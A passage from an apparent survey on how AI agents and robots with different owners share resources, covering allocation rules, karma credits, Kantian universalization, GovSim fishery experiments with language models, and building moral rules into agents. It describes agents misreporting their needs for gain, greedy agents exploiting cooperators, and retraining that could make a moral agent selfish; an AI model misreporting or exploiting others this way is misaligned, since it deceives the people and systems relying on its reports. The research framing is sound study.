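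Woodgate and Ajmeri have since designed a successor, PriNE, in which each agent combines several ethical principles. According to *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), societies of PriNE agents were fairer and more sustainable than those that followed a single principle, again in a berry-harvesting simulation. Different scenarios may need different ways of combining the principles.

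Robots with different owners would immediately face the problem of getting reliable information about each other, which these simulations leave out. RAWL-E agents observe every other agent's well-being directly, and the cars know each other's costs. Mashayekhi and colleagues also assume that the cars share their experience truthfully, and they treat false information as outside the scope of their work.

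### Why robots would misreport

Suppose the charger follows the greatest-total rule and B claims that a minute of charging is worth 4 points when it is really worth 1. B then charges first, for 30 minutes, A gets the other 30, and C gets none. The true total falls from 170 points to 120. B's owner gains 30 points, and the owners of A and C lose 80 between them.

Under the other rules, agents can gain from different lies. If the charger divides the hour in proportion to need, B can claim to need 70 minutes. The claims then total 140 minutes, so B gets half the hour, which is the 30 minutes it really needs. If A and C inflated their claims by the same factor, everyone would get the same share as if all three had been honest. Universalization (asking what would happen if every agent did the same) brings out this kind of result.

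Under maximin, a robot can gain by appearing worse off than it is. If A claims that a minute is worth only 1 point to it, the division becomes 24 minutes for A, 24 for B and 12 for C. A doubles its time and actually gets 72 points, while B, the robot that the rule was supposed to protect, drops from 30 points to 24. An equal split gives the robots no reason to lie about value, because the shares don't depend on it. B's owner could still register a second robot that doesn't need charging, collect two shares of 15 minutes, and use both for B if the charger lets robots swap slots.

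The general reason for this trouble is a theorem about one-off allocations without payments, which Hylland proved in 1980 and Elokda and colleagues cite. It assumes at least three possible allocations and puts no limits on what the users may want. Under these assumptions, only one kind of lottery makes honesty always each user's best policy and never passes up a change that would help someone and hurt nobody. It draws a user at random and carries out that user's favourite allocation. If the user has several favourites, a second user chooses among them, and so on.

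At the charger, this means that the robots draw lots and each in turn takes what it needs from the time left. No robot gains by lying. Averaged over the six possible orders, the robots earn 135 points in total, slightly more than they get from division in proportion to need. On a given day, though, the lottery may leave A with 10 minutes or B with none. The theorem does not cover the equal split because each robot at the charger cares only about its own minutes, whereas the theorem allows for a much wider range of wishes. Neither the lottery nor the equal split takes account of urgency, and Elokda and colleagues argue that if a one-off rule tried to, every user would report the greatest urgency possible.

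### Checks, fines and payments

The charger can verify some claims itself. A battery's charge level shows roughly how many minutes a robot can use, so B's claim to need 70 would fail immediately. The value of a minute is harder to check because it depends on the errand. The owner holds the evidence for it, such as a customer's order or a patient's condition, and may have good reasons to keep it private.

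The owners could agree to occasional audits, with a fine for false claims. B gains 30 points by lying under the greatest-total rule. If an auditor checks one claim in ten and B keeps the charge even when caught, the fine must exceed 300 points, the value to B of ten full charges, for B to lose by lying on average. An honest owner whose urgent delivery was canceled at the last minute might also be fined, unless the auditor could tell bad luck from a lie.

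Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile without anyone checking the reports. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The charger picks the division with the greatest reported total, and each robot's owner pays the amount by which that robot's presence reduces the others' total points. In this example, one unit of money is worth one point. With honest reports, A gets 50 minutes, B gets none and C gets 10. Without A, B and C would earn 70 points in total. With A there, they earn 20, so A's owner pays 50. C's presence reduces A and B's total by 10 points, so C's owner pays 10. B's owner pays nothing.

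If B again claims 4 points a minute, it takes 30 minutes, and the other two robots earn 90 points instead of the 170 they would earn without B. B's owner has to pay the difference, 80, for a charge that is really worth 30. B's lie therefore loses its owner 50, exactly as much as it reduces the group's total.

This works only if a unit of money is worth the same to every owner. Suppose B's owner is so rich that a unit matters only a quarter as much to it as to the others. A minute of charge is still worth 1 point to B, but its owner will now honestly offer 4 units for it. The division is again 30, 30 and 0, so a rich owner's honest offer can do as much damage as a poor owner's lie. B's owner pays 80 units, which are worth 20 points to it, and comes out 10 points ahead.

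Many people have objected to pricing public resources because it favours the wealthy. Elokda and colleagues describe the history of Manhattan's congestion charge. The economist William Vickrey thought of this kind of pricing for New York's subway in 1952, and a charge on drivers finally began in January 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. American drivers have nicknamed motorway lanes with a variable toll "Lexus lanes". Giving everyone an equal number of credits and letting them trade doesn't fully solve the problem. A driver who gives way can sell the credits, but wealthy drivers still have a lasting advantage because they can buy them, as Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) point out in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*.

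### Credits earned by giving way

Karma schemes replace money with credits that nobody can buy or sell. An agent gains credits when it gives way and spends them when it wants to go first. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a scheme for self-driving cars at crossroads. Two cars that meet there will probably never meet again, so a car that gives way can't rely on the other to return the favour. With karma, it can use the credits it gained to go first when it meets a different car.

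This example adapts one from *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) to robots at the passage. Robots D and E meet there with 9 credits each. D has an urgent errand and E doesn't. A round then goes as follows:

1. Each robot sends a sealed bid of no more than its balance. D bids 6 and E bids 2.
2. D has the higher bid, so it goes and E waits. If the bids were equal, a single coin toss that both robots could see would decide.
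3. D pays the 6 credits it bid, which leaves it with 3.
4. The payments of all the winners go into a pool, which the scheme divides equally among all the robots. If every meeting between two robots brings in 6 credits, each robot gets 3 back. D ends the round with 6 credits and E with 12.

In Censi and colleagues' original version, the winner gives credits directly to the loser, without a pool. In either case, the total number of credits stays the same. Two more meetings, with a third robot F, return every robot to its starting balance.

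| Meeting | Urgent robot | Other robot | Balances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D has 9, bids 6 | E has 9, bids 2 | D 6, E 12 |
| 2 | E has 12, bids 6 | F has 9, bids 3 | E 9, F 12 |
| 3 | F has 12, bids 6 | D has 6, bids 1 | F 9, D 9 |

Each robot has gone first when it was in a hurry and waited once when it wasn't. A robot can still bid high for an errand that isn't urgent, but it will then have fewer credits for urgent ones. The 2022 paper describes this as a budget on how often an agent can declare high urgency.

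A smaller case shows why repetition helps. A fast lane has room for half the cars, and each car has one token to last two days. On each day, a car has an even chance of being in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues (2025) state that if being in a hurry makes the fast lane more than three times as valuable, a car's best policy on the first day is to offer its token only when it is in a hurry, whatever the other cars do. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one-off decisions.

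Censi and colleagues tested karma on simulated, purely self-interested cars. They computed equilibria, meaning bidding policies from which no car could gain by deviating alone, and then simulated 200 cars over 1,000 time periods. Each car was in a hurry half the time. Choosing the winner at random was the least efficient and least fair method. When the cars gave future costs about 85% of the weight of present ones, the karma scheme performed almost as well as a central controller given every car's urgency. Cars that gave future costs no weight bid all their credits whenever they were in a hurry, and the results were much worse, though still better than random choice.

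Selfish cars could also do better as a group than frank ones, because they adjusted their bids to the credits they had left. When every car bid 1 if it was in a hurry and 0 if not, the outcome was less efficient than the equilibrium among selfish cars that gave the future at least 40% of the weight of the present.

People are less calculating than these simulated cars, so the 2024 study also tested karma on 400 people recruited online. They played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, the computer paired them at random and told each person privately how many points winning would be worth. In half the groups, a win was equally likely to be worth 1 or 5 points. In the others, it had a 25% chance of being worth 9 points and was otherwise worth 1. The study compared karma with random allocation. Asking people how urgent their need was and believing them would have roughly the same result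 as random allocation, since they would all give the highest answer.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than they would have under random allocation. Results ranged from about 1% worse to 17% better, well below what ideal play could have achieved. The researchers ranked participants by score and compared each tenth with the same tenth under random allocation. Only the bottom tenth did worse with karma, and it was mostly people who had dropped out, leaving the computer to bid zero for them. The most common mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Participants whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium policy got almost the full benefit. Software could follow that policy exactly, so robots might do better than these people.

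Food banks in the United States already use a very similar system. They bid for donated food with credits called shares, and at the end of each day the system redistributes the spent shares among all of them. Elokda and colleagues cite research that found it increased participation and helped donations move more freely.

The closest test to the charger example is a simulation in *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (Elokda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) of a workplace charging station that could serve a quarter or a third of its users at a time. Drivers' departure times, charging needs and trip urgency varied from day to day, and drivers bid karma every hour. The paper compares karma bidding with serving drivers in order of arrival and in order of deadline.

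Drivers waited past their deadlines the longest when the station served them in order of arrival, less under karma, and the least when it put the earliest deadline first. When the researchers also counted urgency, karma gave the best results because drivers with urgent trips waited much less. The comparison is rather generous to the earliest-deadline rule, which relies on drivers to report their deadlines truthfully. It is also generous to karma, since the simulated drivers all had the same kind of car and bid according to a policy that took about 48 hours to compute. Hourly bidding would be a nuisance for people, and the researchers expect software to do it for them.

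Karma requires agents that return often and care about their later turns, so it would be little use to a robot that passes through a building once. Karma also requires reliable identities, because otherwise an owner whose robot runs out of credits could re-register it under a new name and collect a fresh allowance.

The scheme also builds in a standard of fairness. The 2025 paper proves that, under certain conditions, karma equilibria maximize Nash welfare over the long run. (One condition, that the values of separate allocations add together, fails for car charging.) Maximizing Nash welfare over a single hour gave the three robots 20 minutes each, regardless of urgency. Maximizing it over many days gives each robot more time when its own need is greatest, but still doesn't compare one robot's needs with another's.

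That seems right for two couriers, but much less clearly so if one robot works for a hospital and carries urgent loads on most of its trips, while the other works for a courier and does so on one trip in ten. With equal credits, the hospital's robot has to divide its credits among many urgent trips, so it will often lose to the courier's robot when the courier has a rare urgent load. Elokda and colleagues would allow some users, such as emergency carers, a greater weight than others. Somebody then has to decide, outside the bidding, who deserves it.

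## Choosing the act one would want every agent to choose

The ways of dividing the charger's hour all relied on something that collects the robots' claims, such as the charger itself or a karma ledger. Two robots that meet on a public pavement may have no such collector, so each has to decide alone. One method is universalization, in which an agent rejects an act if it wouldn't want every agent in its position to do the same. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow.

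### Two principles for machines in public space

*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) applies Kant's idea to delivery robots, driverless cars and other machines with different owners that share roads, pavements and parking spaces. It proposes two principles. One is "cooperate first", which means a machine should try to cooperate and consider alternatives only if there are problems. The other is that each machine should consider the "K-question": what action would I want all of us to take? For example, robots from different makers might go in single file through a narrow stretch of pavement to leave room for pedestrians, even if this slows the robots down. Loke also suggests certifying robots as cooperative before they operate in public.

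Loke compares the principles in the stag hunt, a standard example from game theory. Two hunters each go after a stag or a rabbit. It takes both of them to catch the stag, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Loke uses letters for the payoffs, and these numbers fit his conditions:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| First hunts rabbit | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

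Under both principles, both hunters go after the stag and get 4 points each. If a share of the stag were worth only 1 point, hunters who cooperate first would still go after it and get 1 each, while hunters who ask the K-question would go after rabbits and get 2 each. The K-question seems the better guide, because an agent that asks it has to check whether cooperating is worthwhile. "Cooperate first" could still be a sensible default for machines that can't work out the payoffs in time, and Loke expects many encounters in shared spaces to resemble the original stag hunt.

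The K-question can fail when the hunters see the situation differently. If the first hunter values a share of the stag at 4 and the second values it at 1, both can ask the question conscientiously, and the first will end up alone with nothing. Even when hunters have the same payoffs, cooperating is the better bet only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too, as with Whiff and Poof. Here that probability has to be above one half, but an agent that relies on the K-question alone never considers it.

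### Sharing a stock that grows back

Universalization matters more in a social dilemma than in a stag hunt, because in a social dilemma an agent can gain by deserting partners who cooperate. Suppose five agents harvest from a stock of 100 units, and whatever they leave doubles before the next harvest, up to a maximum of 100. If each agent takes x, the remaining 100 − 5x doubles to 200 − 10x, so the stock recovers fully as long as x is no more than 10. An agent that asks what it would want all five to take every round therefore takes 10. If all five do this, each gets 120 units over twelve rounds. If each took 20, the first harvest would empty the stock.

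If one agent takes 20 units every round while the others take 10, the first harvest leaves 40 units, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40. The agents then want 60 units in total, so the third harvest empties the stock. If they split the last 40 units in proportion to their demands, the greedy agent ends up with about 53 units in total and the others with about 27 each. If one agent takes 11 units instead of 10, the stock lasts longer. It is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 before successive harvests, and the sixth harvest empties it.

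A selfish agent with enough foresight would therefore hold back too, at least for a while. The difference would show in the twelfth and last round, when a selfish agent could take the 60 units the others leave and suffer no consequences.

### When the agents need to do different things

The K-question gives a poor result at the passage. Each robot prefers both waiting, which scores 0 points, to both crashing, so both wait indefinitely. "Cooperate first" is no better if cooperating means giving way.

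The robots could ask instead what coin toss they would want both to use. If each goes with probability p, independently of the other, each gets on average

3p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) − 10p² = 5p − 15p².

The robots' average payoff is highest, at about 0.42, when each goes with probability p = 1/6. They then crash in 1 of every 36 meetings on average, and both wait in 25. This is only slightly more than selfish robots would get. If each made the best reply to the other's probability of going, both would go with probability 1/5 and average 0.40.

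A rule that assigns roles does far better. Suppose both robots follow the rule "the robot on the right goes and the other waits", with "right" defined by the building's floor plan. The robot on the right gets 3 and the other gets 2, so a robot that is on the right half the time averages 2.5. Both robots follow the same rule but act differently. Self-interest is also enough to keep them following it. If the robot on the left went anyway, it would lose 10 instead of gaining 2, and if the robot on the right waited, it would get 0 instead of 3.

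"The robot on the left goes" would work equally well, so the robots can't use the K-question to choose between the two rules. The owners have to choose one beforehand. They should also check whose robots end up on which side, because robots from a depot at the right-hand end of the corridor may get the 3 points nearly every time.

Identical language models have the same difficulty, which Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. In one of their tasks, two agents that can't communicate have to collect eight objects, and they get nothing in any step where both choose the same one. If both agents choose at random with the same probabilities, their chance of picking different objects is at most seven in eight on the first step, and their chance of collecting everything in the minimum four steps is at most 27%, whichever model they run on.

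A role helps only when the agents connect it to the same division of the work. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help by itself. With no randomness in their choices, the agents never finished the task, because the labels didn't determine which objects belonged to whom. Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out from the scene how to divide the whole job and take the part that matched its role. Success rose to 99.3%, compared with 40.7% for agents that simply chose the most useful action and 72.7% for agents that tried to predict each other's choice.

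### Agents in unequal positions

The economist John Roemer formalized the K-question for games. In a symmetric game, where all agents have the same options and payoffs, a simple Kantian equilibrium is an act that every agent would most want all of them to choose. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no agent can gain by changing its act alone. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) reports Roemer's claim that Kantian reasoning solves the two biggest problems of Nash reasoning, the overuse of shared resources and free-riding. In the example with a stock of 100, Kantian reasoning leads each agent to take 10 units.

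Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, point out that "everyone does the same" stops making sense when the agents differ. Ten units might be a large harvest for one agent and a small one for another. Roemer's answer is to compare changes instead of acts. A set of acts is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would want everyone to scale their act up or down by the same factor. In symbols, if agent i's payoff is u and the agents' acts are x₁ to xₙ, then

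uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ uᵢ(ρx₁, …, ρxₙ)

for every agent i and every positive factor ρ. In the additive version, everyone adds or subtracts the same amount.

For example, robots A and B harvest the same field, and the yield per hour falls as their combined hours rise. If a robot works x of the X combined hours, its payoff is x(16 − X) − kx²/2, where the last term is the loss from wear. B wears out twice as fast as A, so k is 1 for A and 2 for B.

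When A works 4 hours and B works 2, their payoffs are 32 and 16. If both scale their hours by ρ, A gets 64ρ − 32ρ² and B gets 32ρ − 16ρ². Both expressions are highest when ρ is 1, so neither robot would gain from a proportional change. But a selfish B would work 3 hours while A kept to 4, raising B's payoff to 18. The table compares the multiplicative and additive equilibria with the Nash equilibrium.

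| | Hours for A, B | Payoffs for A, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.4, 2.9 | 28.6, 16.9 | 45.5 |
| Multiplicative | 4, 2 | 32, 16 | 48 |
| Additive | 3.4, 2.5 | 28.4, 19.1 | 47.5 |

Both Kantian versions raise the total, but compared with when both robots are selfish, B does worse under the multiplicative version and A does slightly worse under the additive one. The owners will therefore disagree about which version to use, as they did about how to divide the charger's hour.

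The outcome can also depend on where the agents start. Suppose the five agents sharing the stock care only about a lasting harvest, and one already takes 30 units while the others take 5 each. Nobody wants a proportional change, because scaling up would run the stock down and scaling down would give everyone less. The same is true of any other split that adds up to 50. Kantian reasoning protects the stock in this case but leaves the unfair division unchanged. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) notes that the outcome under Roemer's approach can depend on both the rule for changing acts and the status quo.

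### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on almost exactly this commons problem. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently. Two other versions replace the fish with grazing land or clean water.

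A run counted as a success if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o, the best model, succeeded in 53.3% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the fifteen models had no successful runs.

To prompt universalization, the researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average the resource lasted four months longer, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit. Many of the models probably needed that information, since on a separate test none of them chose a sustainable harvest more than about 30% of the time when deciding alone. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from thinking about everyone and how much came from knowing the limit.

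*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs for each model and added some newer models. The table gives the average number of months, out of twelve, that the lake's fish lasted.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
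| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

The stronger models kept the lake's fish from running out with or without the sentence, and it didn't help the weakest. GPT-4o also kept the fish from running out either way, but with the sentence each agent's total catch rose from 71 tons to 116. It had been fishing too little, so the limit apparently helped a model that underfished as well as those that overfished.

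Researchers have since tested newer models in harder versions of the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed 7 units a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings couldn't cover that. With a lake of 100, the groups lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When the agents could also write laws and vote on them, the figure was 75%, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

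When the lake's capacity shrank to 56, almost every group failed, with or without laws. Such a lake yields 28 units a round, which is 5.6 for each of five agents, so equal shares would eventually starve them all. It could feed exactly four. As at the passage, the agents could do well only by doing different things, but here one of them would have to leave. (A treasury stocked in advance made it possible to keep all five, and some groups did.)

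Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without conversation between agents, using a 2026 model from the Qwen3.5 family. Agents that chose the most useful action kept the resource going for 26.5% of the twelve rounds on average. Agents that predicted each other's harvests did only a little better, at 32.2%, because they expected others to take a lot and so took a lot first. Agents that worked out a division for the whole group and took their own part reached 85.2%. Their method is close to asking the K-question, and their result is stronger evidence than the result from the 2024 prompt because they had to work out their shares themselves.

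In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied a related game in which four agents share a renewable pool. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for all twelve rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a "king", who acted last and could take everything that remained. GPT-5's groups failed every time, and o3's succeeded in two runs out of five. The collapses had little to do with poor arithmetic, since GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly on a test of sustainable shares but its groups with a king collapsed in the first round. Applying the test "what if everyone did this?" also gives a king no clear answer, because the other three agents can't take everything that remains.

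Simpler programs can learn to universalize in the same fishery. Bharadwaj and colleagues' program estimates how good each act would be if every agent chose it, and updates that estimate only after rounds in which every agent did choose it. Groups of 5 and of 200 learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake, and every agent caught 120 tons over twelve months. Ordinary learning programs, each pursuing its own reward, tried to take more than 40 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month.

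But this worked only when the programs shared a sequence of random numbers, so that they all tried the same acts at the same time during training. Without the shared sequence, their choices rarely matched and they learned very little. Five programs trained without it made the lake last 5.4 months on average, and 200 emptied it in the first month. Robots with different owners would need to agree on the random numbers in advance.

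### The same act under different descriptions

An old objection to universalization is that the answer depends on how the agent describes its act. "Take 20 tons" fails the test, but "Take 20 tons if your serial number ends in 4471" passes because hardly any other robot fits the description and the lake can sustain the loss. An agent could excuse almost anything this way. Banning all such conditions would also rule out "the robot on the right goes", which treats robots differently but is the best rule available at the passage. A reasonable test might be whether an agent would still want the rule if it didn't know which role it would have. It would then no longer want the serial-number rule. That test may be hard to program. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020), which introduced Kantian equilibria to researchers who work on software agents, leaves the effect of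 how an act is described to further study.

Language models are very sensitive to descriptions. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but described it as a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents have to clear it at a loss to themselves. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, lasted all twelve months without the extra sentence, and so did most of the other models that had failed. In some runs the agents discussed a rota for the rubbish, which they had never done for the fish. Rehm found something similar with a law that removed one agent from the group. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot showed at once who would go, and 55% when the removal was due only in a later round.

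The description also determines who counts as "everyone". If the two delivery firms from the earlier example ask what price they would want both to charge, the answer is the high price that harmed the shops, so universalizing among the sellers alone justifies a cartel. Similarly, if five agents know that their harvest ends after twelve rounds, each would want all of them to take 20 units in the last round. That gives each agent a total of 130 units instead of 120 and leaves nothing for later users. An agent will consider outsiders such as the shops and later users only if its principal or designer has described the situation broadly enough to include them.

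### When the others don't comply

An agent that asks the K-question imagines that everyone will act as it does, which may be false. Suppose four agents recalculate the sustainable equal share before every harvest, while the fifth always takes 20. The stock before each harvest is 100, 80, 56 and then 27, and the fourth harvest empties it. That is only one round later than if the four had kept taking 10, because each recalculation assumes that the fifth agent will take the same reduced share.

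The assumption that other agents will reach the same conclusion is safest for copies of one system. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that agents with the same source code can literally reason alike, but agents from different developers can't count on this. The program Bharadwaj and colleagues present doesn't detect an agent that never cooperates. They suggest adding a test of whether the other agents are Kantian and having the program act selfishly if they aren't.

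Conversation can sometimes restrain a greedy agent. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with selfish instructions to groups of four GPT-4o agents. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini sustained the lake for twelve months in every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much at first and then agreed to a limit, and the others cut their own catches when necessary. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average. With three GPT-4o-minis and two DeepSeek-V3s, the lake collapsed after the first harvest, before the agents had talked.

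If the greedy agent can't be persuaded, the others can follow Regan's method and make the best plan they can given what it does. With one agent taking 20 units a round, the other four can keep the stock at 100 by taking 7.5 each. Over twelve rounds they get 90 units each and the greedy agent gets 240. An owner who expected the others to respond like this would have good reason to send a greedy robot.

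## Building a rule into agents and testing whether they keep it

An owner can gain by sending a greedy robot into a cooperative group, so the other owners will want some assurance that each robot has the agreed rule built in and will keep it even when breaking it would benefit its owner. How much assurance they can get depends partly on how the rule is built in. Designers can write it as explicit logic, reward the agent for keeping it during training, or give it to a language model through instructions or further training.

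### Writing the rule as logic

Suppose the two firms at the passage agree that if exactly one robot has an urgent load, that robot goes, and otherwise the robot on the right goes. A designer can write this as a short program that takes three facts (whether its own load is urgent, whether the other robot's is, and which robot is on the right) and returns "go" or "wait". Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of meeting, so an inspector can check that exactly one robot goes in each. Every extra fact doubles the number of cases, but a computer can still check the million or so that 20 facts produce. Building in the rule through rewards or a language model doesn't allow such a complete check.

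The check doesn't cover what the robots perceive. Suppose the robot on the left has an urgent load, the robot on the right has an ordinary one, and each misjudges the other's load 2% of the time. The left robot should go. But if the right robot mistakes the urgent load for an ordinary one, it goes too, so they crash in almost 2% of these meetings even though both programs are correct.

Logic also fails in situations that the designer's facts don't cover. If a robot breaks down at the right-hand end of the corridor, the other will wait until somebody comes to help. An inspector can at least trace this failure to a particular line and add a fourth fact. Most of the effort goes into this kind of work and into defining words like "urgent" precisely enough for a machine to apply.

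### Rewarding moral choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, gets a number after each one, and gradually learns to prefer actions that bring higher numbers. Designers can build in a rule by choosing those numbers. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this for several moral theories in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), mainly using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

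A selfish agent learns from its own payoff, R. The moral agents learn from different rewards, some of which also depend on the other player's payoff, R′. The table gives the rewards for three outcomes, assuming the other player cooperated in the previous round.

| Agent | Reward | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | R | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | R + R′ | 5 | 6 | 4 |
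| Deontological (duty-based) | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between R and R′) ÷ (R + R′) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When the agent defects against a cooperator, R is 4 and R′ is 1, so the equality reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. This outcome is the best one for the selfish agent, but all four moral agents get more from mutual cooperation. The equality agent gets as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, because the two players' payoffs are equal in both cases.

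The researchers trained every pairing of agents for 10,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents always ended up cooperating with each other, but a selfish agent exploited them in every run. The utilitarian agent keeps cooperating with a defector because that gives it a reward of 5 (1 + 4), while defecting gives it only 4 (2 + 2). The deontological agent could defect against a defector without penalty, but it gets no reward for doing so, and it kept cooperating. In two games with less conflict between the players, the selfish agent exploited these agents in a little over half the runs of one and at most 43% of the runs of the other.

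Equality agents protected themselves from the selfish agent by defecting, but they also defected against each other in half the runs and exploited the other moral agents in 15–20%. In the main experiment, rewarding equality therefore produced less equality than rewarding kindness did. Equality agents learned to cooperate fully only when Tennant and colleagues trained them for much longer. It is hard to tell from a reward formula alone what an agent will learn.

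Some rewards also need more information than others. The utilitarian and equality agents must know the other player's payoff, which an owner may misreport, while the deontological agent only has to remember the other player's last move. None of these agents could apply its rule in a different situation, such as at the charger, because each stored only a value for each action after each pair of previous moves.

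### Moral agents in mixed company

Robots with different owners will often meet robots that learned from different rewards. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents together, with eight of one type and one each of eight others. The nine types were the five in the table and four hostile ones, such as an agent rewarded for defecting against cooperators. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round. The payoffs were slightly harsher than before, with 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

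Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority reached about 70% cooperation. Those with a deontological majority reached about 60%, although the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They tended to choose aggressive partners, who then exploited them. They probably did this because they were penalized only for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. All the agents made some random moves, so a deontological agent that chose a cooperative partner would occasionally break its norm by accident. It could avoid this by choosing defectors, but at the group's expense.

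Selfish agents defected most of the time in nearly every population. Among utilitarians, they cooperated for a while, but their cooperation rate then fell to about 10%. Only a majority of equality agents had a lasting effect, raising the selfish agents' rate to close to 40%, even though the population as a whole cooperated less than those with other well-meaning majorities. The other majorities probably had less effect on selfish agents because unconditional cooperators give them little reason to change. A designer who wants the most cooperation overall might choose a different reward from one who wants to get selfish newcomers to cooperate.

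### Agents that learn virtues

The kindness reward is a fixed bonus for one act, which is quite different from what philosophers mean by a virtue. Stenseke (2022) tried to model virtue more closely in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*. Each agent's dispositions are neural networks that determine how it responds to what it encounters. After each action, the agent adjusts these dispositions according to whether the action raised or lowered its eudaimonia (Greek for "flourishing"). The designer decides what counts as flourishing.

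Stenseke put a population of these agents in a simulated world called BridgeWorld, where they had to balance cooperation and self-interest to prosper. The agents learned to handle its cooperation problems from experience, without a list of right and wrong acts. Designers could choose different virtues for different jobs, since a driverless lorry needs different traits from a robot that helps with childcare. But these agents would be hard to inspect, because their dispositions are numbers in a network instead of a rule that someone can read.

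### Teaching a rule to a language model

The easiest way to give a language model a rule is to write it in the instructions. Anyone can read them, and the model can try to apply the rule to situations the designer never listed. But the model may not follow the instructions. In the GovSim fishery, the added sentence about overfishing didn't help the weakest model. An owner can also change the instructions after an inspector has approved them.

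Further training is harder to undo. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used their moral rewards to train a version of Gemma 2, a small open language model, with the harsher payoffs and a penalty of 3. The training needed only one graphics processor. They described the game in the prompt without naming it and called the choices "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't simply repeat what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma. They also asked the model which action would bring the highest score, so the moral rewards had to counteract an instruction to be selfish.

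During training, the model played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. With its own payoff as the reward, it learned to defect. With the utilitarian reward it learned to cooperate, and with the deontological reward it almost never defected against a cooperator. A fourth version was rewarded with its own payoff, minus 3 whenever it defected against a player that had just cooperated. It cooperated about half the time but also avoided defecting against cooperators. This version is probably the most interesting for robots with different owners, because it follows that norm without being so easy to exploit.

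The researchers also trained a model to be selfish for 500 episodes, then gave it a moral reward for another 500. In later tests it behaved much like the models that had received only moral rewards. This suggests that selfish agents may be retrained to act morally, but an owner could presumably use the same method to make a moral agent selfish.

To test whether the rules carried over, the researchers tried the models on four other games and renamed the actions. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model kept cooperating even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total payoff. It seems to have learned "cooperate" instead of "maximize the total payoff". Training on the prisoner's dilemma alone could hardly have taught it the difference, because both rules lead to the same action in that game.

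The training also had unintended effects. The models had partly tied the rule to the labels "action1" and "action2", so their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the labels' meanings. When a prompt used the same labels but had no payoffs, the models still tended to choose as they had in the game, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's last move.

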